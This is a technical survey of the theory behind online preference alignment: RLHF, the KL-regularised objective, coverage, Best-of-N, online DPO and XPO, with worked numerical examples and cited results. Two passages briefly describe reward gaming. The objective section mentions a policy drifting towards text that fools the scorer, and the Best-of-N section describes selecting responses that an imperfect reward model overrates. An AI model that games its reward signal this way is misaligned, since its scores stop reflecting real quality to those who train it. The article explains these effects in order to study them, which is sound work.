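# Statistical and computational trade-offs in online preference alignment

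## Rewards, samples and the two costs

Online alignment improves a language model after its main training. A developer has a model that already writes fluent text answer prompts, collects judgements of the answers, and updates the model on those judgements while it continues to produce new answers. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Developers now use a similar loop to train models on mathematics and programming, with automatic checkers instead of people judging the answers.

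The loop has two costs: collecting judgements and generating answers to judge. They need not rise together, since a developer can generate a thousand answers and send only two for judgement. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) studied how far one can substitute for the other. They proved that a learner can need only a little feedback even when the starting model almost never produces a good answer, but that it must then generate many answers or search over reward parameters. Most of the terms below are theirs.

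### Prompts, responses and feedback

A prompt x is the text given to the model, such as a question or a theorem to prove. A response y is the complete text the model returns. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with some randomness at each step, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. A language model is therefore a *policy* π, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response to a prompt. Alignment starts from the *base model*, or reference policy, π_ref, which is usually pretrained on a very large body of text and often finetuned on examples of good answers.

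Feedback takes one of two forms. The simpler is a score between 0 and some maximum R_max. For example, a proof checker gives 1 or 0, and a grader with a rubric might give marks out of ten. Scores can be noisy. Foster and colleagues assume only that the scores for a given prompt x and response y average to a fixed, unknown true reward r(x,y).

The other form, and the one on which RLHF grew up, is the pairwise preference. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To connect such choices to rewards, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

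P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

Only the difference between the two rewards matters here, so comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of reward. This is harmless, as the next formula will show. Comparisons also measure large gaps poorly. The better response wins about 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and about 99.3% with a gap of 5, and a labeller who picks the better response 99.3% of the time is hard to tell from one who does so 99.9% of the time. Because of this, when Foster and colleagues convert their main algorithm from scores to preferences, the guarantee stays the same except that the number of labels grows by a factor of exp(R_max).

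Developers also differ in when they collect feedback. In *offline* alignment, the learner (the training algorithm, together with whoever runs it) samples every labeled response directly from the base model, then trains on that fixed dataset. In *online* alignment, the learner uses earlier feedback to choose later responses. In the online protocol, prompts arrive at random from a fixed distribution. For each prompt, the learner may choose up to N responses and request a score for each, or request none. When it has finished collecting feedback, it outputs a final policy.

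Online methods are appealing because a fixed dataset contains nothing about kinds of answer that the base model never gave. In practice, their advantage appears real but small. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on fresh samples slightly outperformed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in several comparisons. In its basic form, DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs.

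### The objective and its optimum

A learner that maximised reward alone could drift anywhere, including towards odd text that happens to fool the scorer. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the base model:

J_β(π) = average reward of π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the *KL-regularised reward*. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over prompts and over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the base model rarely generates. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily.

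Unusually for an objective in machine learning, this one has an exact solution, and Lambert goes through the algebra in full. In outline: for one prompt, put both terms under a single average, so that the quantity to maximise is the mean of r − β log(π/π_ref). Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the same quantity is −β times the mean of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The expression π_ref · exp(r/β) is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not add up to 1. Call its sum Z(x), divide by it, and the result is a proper policy:

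π★(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π★). The learner cannot affect the first term, and the KL penalty is zero only when π equals π★, so π★ is the optimum. It is the base model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by β · KL(π ‖ π★). In the theory, a learner succeeds if this shortfall is at most some small ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding 5 to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and leaves π★ unchanged, which is why comparisons can be enough.

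The developer does not know the rewards in the formula for π★. Even with known rewards, the normalizing constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. As *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) points out, this constant is generally intractable, so the developer cannot sample from π★ directly and has to approximate it with draws from the base model and evaluations of the reward.

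### A two-response example

Suppose there is one prompt and only two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The base model writes the good one with probability 0.01. Set β = 0.1.

The good response gets weight 0.01 × exp(1/0.1) = 0.01 × exp(10) ≈ 220.26, and the bad one gets 0.99 × exp(0) = 0.99. Dividing the good response's weight by the total gives its probability under the optimal policy, which is about 0.9955, up from 0.01.

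Now set β = 1 and change nothing else. The good response's weight is 0.01 × 2.718, or about 0.027, against 0.99 for the bad one. The optimal policy gives it a probability of about 0.027. The optimum has hardly moved! Nothing has gone wrong in the optimisation; at this price one point of reward simply does not pay for a large departure from the base model. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the general pattern: the regularised optimum deliberately keeps probability on lower-reward responses in order to stay near the reference. (The even split, for these numbers, falls at β ≈ 0.22.)

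The choice of β also affects how meaningful a guarantee is. With β = 1, the base model falls short of the optimum by only 0.007, so a learner with a tolerance of ε = 0.01 could return the base model and meet its target without learning anything about which response is better. With β = 0.1, the base model's shortfall is 0.53, and the learner must improve on it to meet the same target. The same paper points out that, for a whole family of results, a small regularised shortfall need not mean that the learner has identified the best response.

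### Coverage

How much help is the base model? The usual measure in this theory is the *coverage coefficient*:

C_cov = the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of π★(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

In the example, the coverage coefficient is 0.9955/0.01, or about 100, when β = 0.1, and about 2.7 when β = 1. It is roughly the number of draws from the base model a learner needs to imitate one draw from the optimum. A low coefficient therefore means good coverage, even though "good coverage" sounds like a high number.

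C_cov is bounded in two ways. No probability exceeds 1, so the ratio for a given response is at most 1/π_ref(y|x). The ratio also equals exp(r/β)/Z(x), where r is at most R_max and Z(x) is at least 1 (it is an average of exponentials of non-negative numbers), so C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β). When β = 0.1, the exponential bound is 22,026, but the rarity of the good response limits the ratio to about 100. When β = 1, the exponential bound is 2.718, and C_cov is just below it.

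So a small coverage coefficient can mean that the base model is good, or only that the penalty is so heavy that the optimal policy differs little from the base model. If the good response has a probability of one in a million and β is back at 0.1, the optimal policy gives it only about 2%, and C_cov is about 21,600, far below a million. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, response coverage, which does not depend on β. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of an optimal response, and it equals 100 for the original example.

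### Linear softmax policies and the two oracles

The number of possible responses is astronomical. Without some structure connecting them, a score for one response would teach the learner nothing about any other, and it would have to try them all. The structure that Foster and colleagues use is about the simplest available. Each prompt and response has a list of d numbers, its features φ(x,y), and the learner chooses among *linear softmax policies*:

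π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β)

Here θ is a list of d adjustable parameters, and the angle brackets stand for the sum of the features weighted by θ. The symbol ∝ means "equal after dividing by whatever makes the total 1". This formula deliberately has the same form as the one for π★. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ★, then the optimal policy is the one with θ = θ★, and learning to answer well means estimating d numbers. The two-response example needs only one feature, equal to 1 for the good response and 0 for the bad one, so θ = 0 gives the base model and θ = 1 gives the optimal policy.

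This is the reason that labels can be few. A modest number of well-chosen responses can pin down d parameters, however many billions of responses there are. The catch lies in getting hold of those well-chosen responses, because the learner cannot simply look them up. It sees a response, and its features, only by drawing it from a model. The theory treats the model as an *oracle*, a black box that the learner may query but not open, and it comes in two strengths:

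- The *weak sampling oracle* takes a prompt and returns one response from the base model, with its features.
- The *strong sampling oracle* takes a prompt and any parameter θ, and returns one response from π_θ, with its features.

The weak oracle is a mild assumption, since language models already generate text from prompts. The strong oracle is a much bigger one. Reweighting whole responses by the exponential of a score is easy to write down, but the reweighted policy may have no simple token-by-token form, so there may be no fast way to sample from it. Foster and colleagues design their algorithms for the weak oracle and prove that their impossibility results hold even with the strong one, which makes both kinds of result stronger.

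In the example, querying the strong oracle at θ = 1 returns the good response 99.55% of the time. The learner isn't given this value, but with only one parameter it can try a few. With hundreds of parameters, the search becomes enormous. Foster and colleagues use this difficulty to show that coverage sets a lower bound on computation even for learners that have the strong oracle.

We describe each algorithm by two counts. T_data is the total number of *reward queries*, or requests for a score, and T_comp is the total number of *sampling queries*, or calls to the oracle. The two are equal if the algorithm requests a score for every response it draws, but T_data is far smaller if it draws many responses and requests scores for only a few.

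### What a count of samples leaves out

The "comp" in T_comp stands for compute, and the number of samples is a reasonable proxy for it. Each query takes at least one step, so an algorithm that must make a million queries must run for at least a million steps, whatever the hardware or network architecture. Optimisation theorists have long counted function evaluations for the same reason. The count also tracks a real expense for developers. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generation can take 70% of the computing resources in reinforcement learning when responses run to 16,000 tokens, and one round of generation for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. That share varies with the size of the model, the task, the spread of response lengths and the cost of scoring, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large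 Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026).

The proxy is incomplete in other ways too. It counts a one-line reply and a 16,000-token proof as one query each. More seriously, it leaves out all the computation the learner does between samples. An algorithm could draw only a few responses, and so have a small T_comp, but then face an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve in reasonable time. For this reason, Huang and colleagues count gradient steps (the small successive updates to a model's parameters during training) as well as samples. A lower bound on T_comp is therefore also a lower bound on running time, but a small T_comp is necessary rather than sufficient for a fast algorithm.

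### Best-of-N: paying for coverage directly

To isolate how many samples coverage requires, suppose the reward function is known and scoring takes no resources, so no labels are needed. The obvious procedure is then *Best-of-N*, which involves no training. It draws N responses from the base model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward.

In the two-response example, Best-of-N fails only if all N draws are bad, which happens with probability 0.99^N. This probability is still 37% with 100 draws, even though the good response turns up once in a hundred draws on average. It falls to about 5% with 300 draws and below 1% with 459. If the base model wrote the good response once in a million draws, reaching 5% would take about three million draws.

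Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. When the scores are exact, the expected reward of Best-of-N falls short of that of a comparison policy by at most a constant times R_max · exp(−N/C), where C is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probabilities and the base model's. Take the β = 0.1 optimum as the comparison, so that C is about 100, and 300 draws give exp(−3), again about 5%. Coverage sets the scale: every further hundred draws cut the failure rate by a factor of about 2.7. (Best-of-N goes after the highest reward and ignores the KL penalty. That is why it still needs hundreds of draws to find the good response when β = 1 and C_cov is only 2.7; the β = 1 optimum seldom gives the good response either.)

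When the scores come from an imperfect reward model, the bound has a second term that *grows* with N, proportional to the typical scoring error times the square root of N. More draws mean more chances to find a bad response that the reward model overrates. The same paper constructs cases in which Best-of-N does lose that much, so the term is not an artefact of the proof. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Sampling can replace labels only to the extent that the existing labels are good enough to rank the sampled responses.

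If the learner has no reward model and must obtain a label for every score, naive Best-of-N needs 300 samples and 300 labels for one prompt. An algorithm that draws 300 samples but needs labels for only a few would be much better if labels are harder to obtain than samples.

### Which cost is the larger one

Foster and colleagues say that feedback is often the tighter constraint because it can require human labelling, heavy code execution or formal proof checking.

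Human labels are expensive compared with computation. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-annotated example and $0.001 to $0.01 per example annotated by a language model. Lambert gives $1 to $10 or more per human preference and less than $0.01 for AI feedback. In the *Balancing the Budget* experiments, finetuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took one hour on a graphics processor that cost $1.75 an hour. At that rate, the $1.00 upper estimate for one human-annotated example would pay for more than half an hour of processor time.

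Proof checking is a weaker example than it was. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that checking the compiled and exported proof took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads with one independent checker, and a little over three minutes on 64 threads with another. That is a lot of computing for a single label, and a training run might use many thousands. But few proofs are nearly that long, and writing this one almost certainly took more work than checking it.

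With coding agents, by contrast, generating an attempt takes much longer than scoring it. In the training runs behind *Dockerless* (2026), which compares ways of scoring an agent's changes to software, one attempt at a task took 2,308 seconds on average and scoring it took between 41 and 180 seconds. Even the slowest scorer accounted for only 7.2% of the combined time, so a method that eliminated scoring but doubled the number of attempts would nearly double the total time. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pipeline that selects which responses to annotate, falls in between. Its experiments used about half their compute to generate responses and half to score them all with an AI judge, though in real use the judge would need to score only the selected ones.

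Generating more samples to reduce the number of labels is thus attractive when the labeller is a person, but often a bad idea when the labeller is a test suite and each answer takes half an hour to produce. The theorems about T_data and T_comp hold in both cases, but they don't account for the time or money each label or sample requires.

### The frozen-features assumption

Linear softmax policies describe a language model in which every layer but the last is frozen. The frozen layers compute the features, and training adjusts only the final weights. Foster and colleagues point to some evidence that finetuning large models works roughly like this in the lazy regime, where training changes the parameters so little that the features stay nearly fixed. They offer the linear softmax model as a starting point.

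The assumption excludes any training that teaches the model new features. If the good and bad responses in the earlier example had identical features, every θ would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, and the odds would stay at 1 to 99 whatever feedback the learner collected. The theory rules out such cases by assuming that the optimal policy belongs to the class. Training all the layers might well solve the problem, because the features would change, but the theory doesn't cover how many labels or samples that would take.

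The restriction to fixed features limits the algorithms more than the lower bounds. A method that works for every kind of network must also work for networks with frozen features, so an impossibility result in this simple setting also rules out a general method. Guarantees for an algorithm that exploits fixed features don't automatically extend to other networks, and Foster and colleagues call the extension to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

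## Online DPO: learning from the model's own answers

Online DPO is one of the simplest algorithms that fit this framework. Unlike basic DPO, it collects new preference pairs from the model during training. It sends every answer it samples for judgement, so the number of labels grows with the number of samples. If good answers are hard to find, it needs many labels as well as many samples.

### One round and its cost

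*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described the loop in a form that later papers adopted. In each round the learner picks a prompt, draws two responses from the current policy, asks a labeller which is better, and updates the policy on that pair. The labeller was also a language model, and it judged each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel out any bias towards the first or second response.

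In the experiments, a small model (PaLM 2-XS) learned from the labels of a large one (PaLM 2-L). Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO by 64% to 8% on summaries, 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness, with ties making up the rest. But the comparison changed both the responses and the judge. The offline model learned from human judgements of older responses, while the online model learned from its own responses, as judged by PaLM 2-L.

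The loop needs a lot of labels. Guo and colleagues used 128 prompts per training step and tracked training over 12,000 steps, which comes to about 1.5 million comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* cites a cost of $0.50 to $1.00 per human label, so human labels for all of them would have cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.5 million.

A learner that refits the policy fully in every round is easier to analyse theoretically. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies this version. In each round, the learner finds the policy that best fits all the pairs so far, draws two responses from it, gets them judged and adds them to the data. A round takes two sampling queries, plus two reward queries if the responses are scored (so T_comp = T_data) or one comparison if the feedback is a preference.

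Sampling from the refitted policy requires the strong oracle if the policy is linear softmax. Ordinary finetuning doesn't have this problem, because a model with updated weights still generates one token at a time.

### The two losses

The formula for the optimal policy can be solved for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log[π★(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Any policy π therefore implies a reward gap between two responses:

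g_π(x,y₁,y₂) = β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]

DPO adjusts the policy until these implied gaps match the feedback. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability σ(gap), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The *logistic loss* is the negative log-probability of the choices the labeller actually made, with y₊ for the winner and y₋ for the loser:

L(π) = −Σ log σ(g_π(x,y₊,y₋))

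In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the base model implies a gap of 0, so it gives each response a 50% chance of winning and has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The optimal policy implies the true gap of 1 and predicts that the good response beats the bad one 73% of the time. Its average loss on such pairs is still 0.58, because the labeller picks the bad response 27% of the time. One comparison therefore carries little information, even when one response is good and the other is bad.

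If the feedback consists of scores r₁ and r₂, the learner can fit the score difference directly with a squared loss:

L(π) = Σ (g_π(x,y₁,y₂) − (r₁ − r₂))²

For linear softmax policies this becomes very simple. The log-ratio log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] equals ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β minus a normalizing term that depends only on the prompt. Multiply by β, subtract, and the normalizing term drops out:

L(θ) = Σ (⟨θ, φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂)⟩ − (r₁ − r₂))²

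This is ordinary least squares, with feature differences as inputs and score differences as outputs. As Foster and colleagues note, the learner needs only the features of responses it has already drawn, so it never has to compute Z(x). Each refit takes polynomial time. If the scores had no noise, d pairs with linearly independent feature differences would determine θ exactly.

### Why poor coverage costs labels

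The fitting is therefore easy, but some pairs carry no information about θ. In the two-response example, a pair of two good or two bad responses has a feature difference of zero, so it adds the same amount to the loss whatever θ is. Only a mixed pair, with one good response and one bad, is informative. When the base model writes the good response with probability 0.01, about one pair in 50 is mixed. When the probability is one in a million, the learner waits half a million rounds on average for a mixed pair and uses a million scores. Until then the gradient of the loss is zero, so a learner that starts at the base model stays there.

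Xie and colleagues turned this into a lower bound, using a single prompt with two possible responses. They show that for any β below about 0.087, there is a base model for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. The bound covers only the first six rounds at β = 0.05, but about the first 134,000 at β = 0.01.

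Foster and colleagues restate the result in terms of coverage. For a fixed number of features and a fixed target accuracy, online DPO can need

T_data ≳ min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

reward queries, where ≳ means "at least, up to constant factors". The second term is the cap on the coverage coefficient from the previous section: a learner loses little by never finding a response so rare that the optimal policy seldom gives it either. If R_max is smaller than β, the whole expression is at most e (about 2.7), and online DPO needs few labels.

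The same bound holds for offline DPO and for versions that draw a large batch between updates. It is a bound on these methods, though, and the learning problem itself is easy. A learner that could choose each of the two responses half the time would see a mixed pair in every second round. Online DPO has no mechanism for this. It practises *passive exploration*, gathering feedback only on whatever the current policy happens to produce. (Xie and colleagues' own remedy is to add an exploration bonus to the loss, which saves labels but makes the loss harder to minimise.)

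### Better policies collect better data

The lower bound describes the wait for useful pairs, but we can infer little from it about how fast online DPO learns once they start to arrive. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study that speed in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Their version of online DPO draws a batch of n pairs from the current policy (this is what "on-policy" means), gets one comparison for each pair, refits the policy on that batch alone, and repeats. Their central idea, the *coverage improvement principle*, is that if the batch is large enough, each update produces a policy whose responses are more informative than the last batch.

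In the two-response example, setting β to about 0.22 makes the optimal policy split evenly between the two responses. Under the base model 2% of pairs are mixed, and under the optimal policy 50% are. If a noisy first batch moves the policy only halfway to the optimum in log-odds, the policy writes the good response 9% of the time, and 17% of its pairs are mixed. The second batch then uses the same number of labels as the first but contains about eight times as many useful comparisons.

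With one feature, the share of mixed pairs is twice the feature's variance under the policy. Kim and colleagues generalise this to d features. They take every weighted sum of the features, divide its variance under the optimal policy by its variance under the sampling policy, and keep the largest ratio. In the example, this ratio is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. They define C★(r) as the largest such ratio for any sampling policy whose parameters lie within distance r of the optimal ones. They fold β into the parameters, so r is a distance in θ/β. C★(r) is at most exp(2r), and it falls to 1 as r goes to 0.

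Their one-step result says that if the current policy is within r of the optimum, then with high probability the next one is within

r_new = √(A · C★(r) / n)

where A collects the terms for the number of features, the noise in the labels and the desired confidence. The new distance goes back into the formula as r, and since C★ shrinks with r, the gains compound.

Suppose the worst case holds, C★(r) = exp(2r), the starting distance is 5, and n is chosen so that the first update halves the distance. The guaranteed distances are then 5, 2.5, 0.21, 0.021 and 0.017. The distance levels off there because C★ is close to 1, which leaves only the ordinary statistical error of a batch of size n. For a learner that kept sampling from the base model, the factor would stay at C★(5), about 22,000, for every pair. By the same formula, that learner would need about 21,000 batches to reach 0.017, while the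 online learner needs four.

However, the guarantee applies only if n exceeds a threshold proportional to C★(R), where R is the largest distance the optimum might be from the base model. If the batch were a ninth of the size, the first bound would be 7.5, which is worse than the starting distance, and the guarantee would never apply. The threshold exists because the first batch comes from the base model, and it takes a number of pairs of the order of the coverage to include some informative ones. This requirement makes the result compatible with Xie and colleagues' lower bound. In the constructions behind the lower bounds, C★(R) is exponential in R, and R is about 1/β when rewards have a range of about 1.

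### What the theorem assumes

This result assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for a fixed true reward, that the optimal policy belongs to the linear softmax class, and that the learner fully minimises the loss in each round. It does not apply to small policy-gradient steps on small batches, which can even make coverage worse as training goes on. Kim and colleagues also need C★(r) to grow regularly with r, which is a mild condition because the bound exp(2r) can always be used in place of C★(r).

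The remaining assumption, which matters more, is that every weighted sum of the features has a variance of at least λ under the optimal policy. The required batch size grows as 1/λ, and λ is very small when the policy nearly always gives the same response. In the example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good response 99.55% of the time, so λ is about 0.0045 and the batch must be over 200 times larger than with λ = 1. The required batch size also includes a factor of 52·exp(4βR), which is about 2,800 when βR = 1. The theorem describes how the required batch size scales and should not be used to choose one.

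### Offline and on-policy totals

Let ε now stand for the distance between the learned and the optimal parameters. Leaving out constants and lesser factors, Kim and colleagues find that:

- an offline learner needs at least C★(R)/ε² labelled pairs in the worst case;
- on-policy DPO needs the larger of C★(R)·log(R/ε) and R²/ε².

The headline figure of C·log(1/ε) for on-policy learning is the first of its two terms. It is the larger one until ε is so small that ordinary statistical error takes over. Both learners pay for coverage, then, but the offline learner pays for it again with every gain in accuracy. (This ε is stricter than the ε for the regularised reward. A parameter distance of ε guarantees a reward shortfall of at most βε², so with β = 0.2 a distance of 0.1 means a shortfall of at most 0.002.)

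The offline bound applies to every estimator, not only DPO. In its main construction, the base model almost always gives one common response and leaves a tiny probability for d others. The optimal policy is nearly uniform, and the learner must estimate the small differences in reward among the rare responses. Measuring a small difference to accuracy ε from noisy comparisons takes about 1/ε² useful pairs. Only about one pair in C★(R) is useful, so the learner needs about C★(R)/ε² pairs in total, which gives the bound.

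Each pair in these counts stands for two samples and one comparison, and the offline bound assumes that the learner has every pair labelled. A learner that looked at the responses first could discard pairs in which the common response appears twice, since their labels carry no information. If each pair gets at most one label, this learner would still have to draw about C★(R)/ε² pairs, but it would need only about 1/ε² labels. The bound therefore applies to the number of samples. On-policy DPO reduces the number of both samples and labels by making useful pairs more common, but it keeps them in a fixed ratio.

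Kim and colleagues also find that the batches can differ in size. The first must be large because coverage is poor at the start, and the last because the target precision is high. If coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the optimum, the batches in between can shrink geometrically, and the total is then about the size of the first and last batches combined.

### Choosing responses by design

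The first batch is so large only because it comes from the base model. Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that draws part of its data from another source and finishes in two rounds.

It builds on *G-optimal design*, a classical method for planning experiments. The experimenter chooses how often to measure each input to make the most uncertain prediction as certain as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that with d features, the best plan reduces the largest prediction variance (in suitable units) to exactly d, however many inputs there are. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter for comparisons, so Kim and colleagues first subtract each prompt's average features.

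In the two-response example, the best plan uses each response half the time. The centred feature then has magnitude ½ and variance ¼, so the quantity to minimise is (½)²/¼ = 1, which equals d. Under the base model's 1-to-99 split, the same quantity is 0.99²/0.0099 = 99 for the good response.

With many prompts, the learner computes the *preferential G-optimal design* in two steps. It first makes a plan over the responses to each prompt separately, then one over all prompts and responses together to decide how often each prompt should appear. This guarantees that the largest variance is at most d², compared with the ideal d.

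In the first round of training, half the data come from the base model and half from the design, and the learner fits a policy with the DPO loss. In the second round, the fitted policy replaces the base model. The design data in the first round give an estimate of θ accurate enough that no response is much more likely under the optimal policy than under the fitted one, so the second round starts with good coverage. About dR²/ε² labelled pairs are enough, with no dependence on C★ or λ. An earlier active method, GSHF, uses batches of comparable size but needs about d rounds and a new exploration policy after each, whereas the learner here can compute the design once, before collecting any labels.

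The sampler requires the learner to know the features of every possible response to every prompt, and to be able to show the labeller any response it chooses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of just 20 tokens. Standard optimisation methods can find a near-optimal design in roughly d steps, but each step requires finding the response with the largest variance, which in general means searching through all of them. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the learner can avoid solving a separate problem for every prompt. The sampler can't be used in the oracle framework, where a learner sees a response's features only after drawing that response from a model. It suits problems with a short list of candidate responses. For free text, the number of labels needed no longer depends on coverage, but the learner would have to enumerate all possible responses, which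 is impossible.

### Experiments

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on language models, but not the design-based sampler. Their first experiment repeats the summarisation task of Guo and colleagues with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model labels the data for both on-policy and offline DPO, which removes the difference in labellers that confounded the earlier comparison. On-policy DPO improved substantially over five rounds. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the pairs from the first round, soon levelled off and got worse after the first pass.

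The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, measured by AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The starting model had a length-corrected win rate of 32.0%. On-policy DPO raised this to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds, while offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes. Offline DPO scored slightly higher on some other benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%).

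These results fit the theory but don't test its main claim. The on-policy runs collected new pairs in every round, so in the summarisation experiment they used five times as many samples and labels as the offline runs. The experiments show that fresh pairs are better than repeated passes over old ones. Testing the separation in sample complexity would require giving both methods the same number of labelled pairs and measuring distance from the optimal policy, which a win rate doesn't provide.

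The chat experiments also revealed a problem with the squared loss. REBEL, an existing method, uses this loss but replaces π_ref in each round with the policy from the previous round. Each round then adds another factor of exp(r/β) to the policy, so the learner ends up with a much weaker penalty than the one it started with. In the two-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy writes the good response only 2.7% of the time, but ten perfect rounds of this kind would raise that to 99.55%, the optimum for β = 0.1. In the experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version that corrects for the moving reference was still improving, at 44.1%.

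## XPO and other optimistic methods: fewer labels, harder optimisation

Online DPO explores passively, whereas in *active exploration* the learner chooses responses because they are informative about the reward. Most active methods rely on *optimism*, an idea that dates back to 1980s work on bandit problems. An optimistic learner treats each uncertain response as if it were as good as the data so far allow, so it either gets a high reward or gets feedback that corrects an overestimate.

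### The XPO objective

Xie and colleagues built optimism into online DPO with one extra term and called the result exploratory preference optimisation (XPO). In each round, the learner draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the base model. A labeller compares the two, and the learner chooses the next policy by minimising

L(π) = α Σ log π(ỹ|x) − Σ log σ(g_π(x,y₊,y₋))

The sum on the right is the usual logistic loss over all pairs so far. The sum on the left is new and runs over all the base-model responses so far, with its weight set by α. Reducing this sum lowers the probability of the sort of response the base model usually writes, which leaves more probability for other responses.

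To see why this amounts to optimism, rearrange the formula for the optimal policy:

β log Z(x) = r(x,y) − β log[π★(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The left side is the best regularised reward that any policy can achieve on prompt x. Replacing π★ with another policy π gives the best achievable value under the rewards that π implies. This value is high when π gives little probability to typical base-model responses. XPO therefore picks the policy that implies the highest achievable value among those that fit the labels equally well.

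In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and θ between −1 and 1, the first pair very probably consists of two bad responses, so only XPO's extra term distinguishes one θ from another. That term is lowest at θ = 1, where the policy produces the good response 99.55% of the time. The next round then has a 98.6% chance of producing a mixed pair, compared with 2% under online DPO. If the base model produced the good response once in a million draws, the optimistic policy would produce it about 2% of the time, and a mixed pair would take about 46 rounds to appear instead of half a million. If the rare response were the worse one, a run of lost comparisons would bring θ back down.

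### When the guarantee helps

For scored rewards and linear softmax policies, Foster and colleagues give XPO's label requirement as

T_data ≲ d² log(1/δ)/ε²

Roughly, one factor of d counts the directions in which new data can differ from the learner's predictions, and the other reflects the size of the policy class. Xie and colleagues' analysis replaces the coverage coefficient with *coverability*, which compares the policies in the class with the best possible sampling distribution instead of with the base model. If there are two responses, sampling each equally often gives a coverability of at most 2, however rarely the base model writes the good one.

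Online DPO can need min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} labels, so XPO's guarantee is an improvement only if this minimum is much larger than d²/ε². With one feature and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 100, which is no smaller than the coverage coefficient in the original example but far smaller than the 21,600 in the one-in-a-million version. At the same ε, d²/ε² is a million with 100 features and 1.6 billion with 4,000, which is about the width of the last layer in a model with 8 billion parameters.

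This comparison is crude because it ignores constants and sets an upper bound for XPO against a lower bound for online DPO. The lower bound assumes a small, fixed d, although a passive learner also needs more labels as d grows. Still, if a base model already solves a task once in a thousand attempts, these bounds give little reason to switch from online DPO to XPO.

### Why the objective is harder to minimise

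With linear softmax policies, the normalizing term cancels from the DPO loss, which leaves the loss convex, or bowl-shaped, so a learner that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. XPO's extra term contains a single log-probability, so nothing cancels:

log π_θ(ỹ|x) = log π_ref(ỹ|x) + ⟨θ, φ(x,ỹ)⟩/β − log Z_θ(x)

The normalizing term log Z_θ(x) is convex in θ, so subtracting it adds a concave term to an otherwise convex objective, and the total can have several local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation problem to get harder as β shrinks. The objective becomes convex again when β is well above R_max, but then the optimal policy stays close to the base model and the learner has little need to explore.

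The two-response example shows a further difficulty. When ỹ is the bad response, the slope of log π_θ(ỹ|x) is −π_θ(good)/β. This is about −10 at θ = 1 but only −0.1 at the base model, or −0.00001 if the base model gives the good response with probability one in a million. A learner that follows the slope from the base model will hardly move. If it has to estimate the slope from samples, it must first draw a good response, which XPO was supposed to make unnecessary.

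With one feature, the learner can try both ends of the parameter's range, but with d features the box of parameters has 2^d corners. Foster and colleagues note that no known algorithm minimises the objective in polynomial time, even when the list of responses is short. They also prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general (discussed in "Why changing the training loss is not enough").

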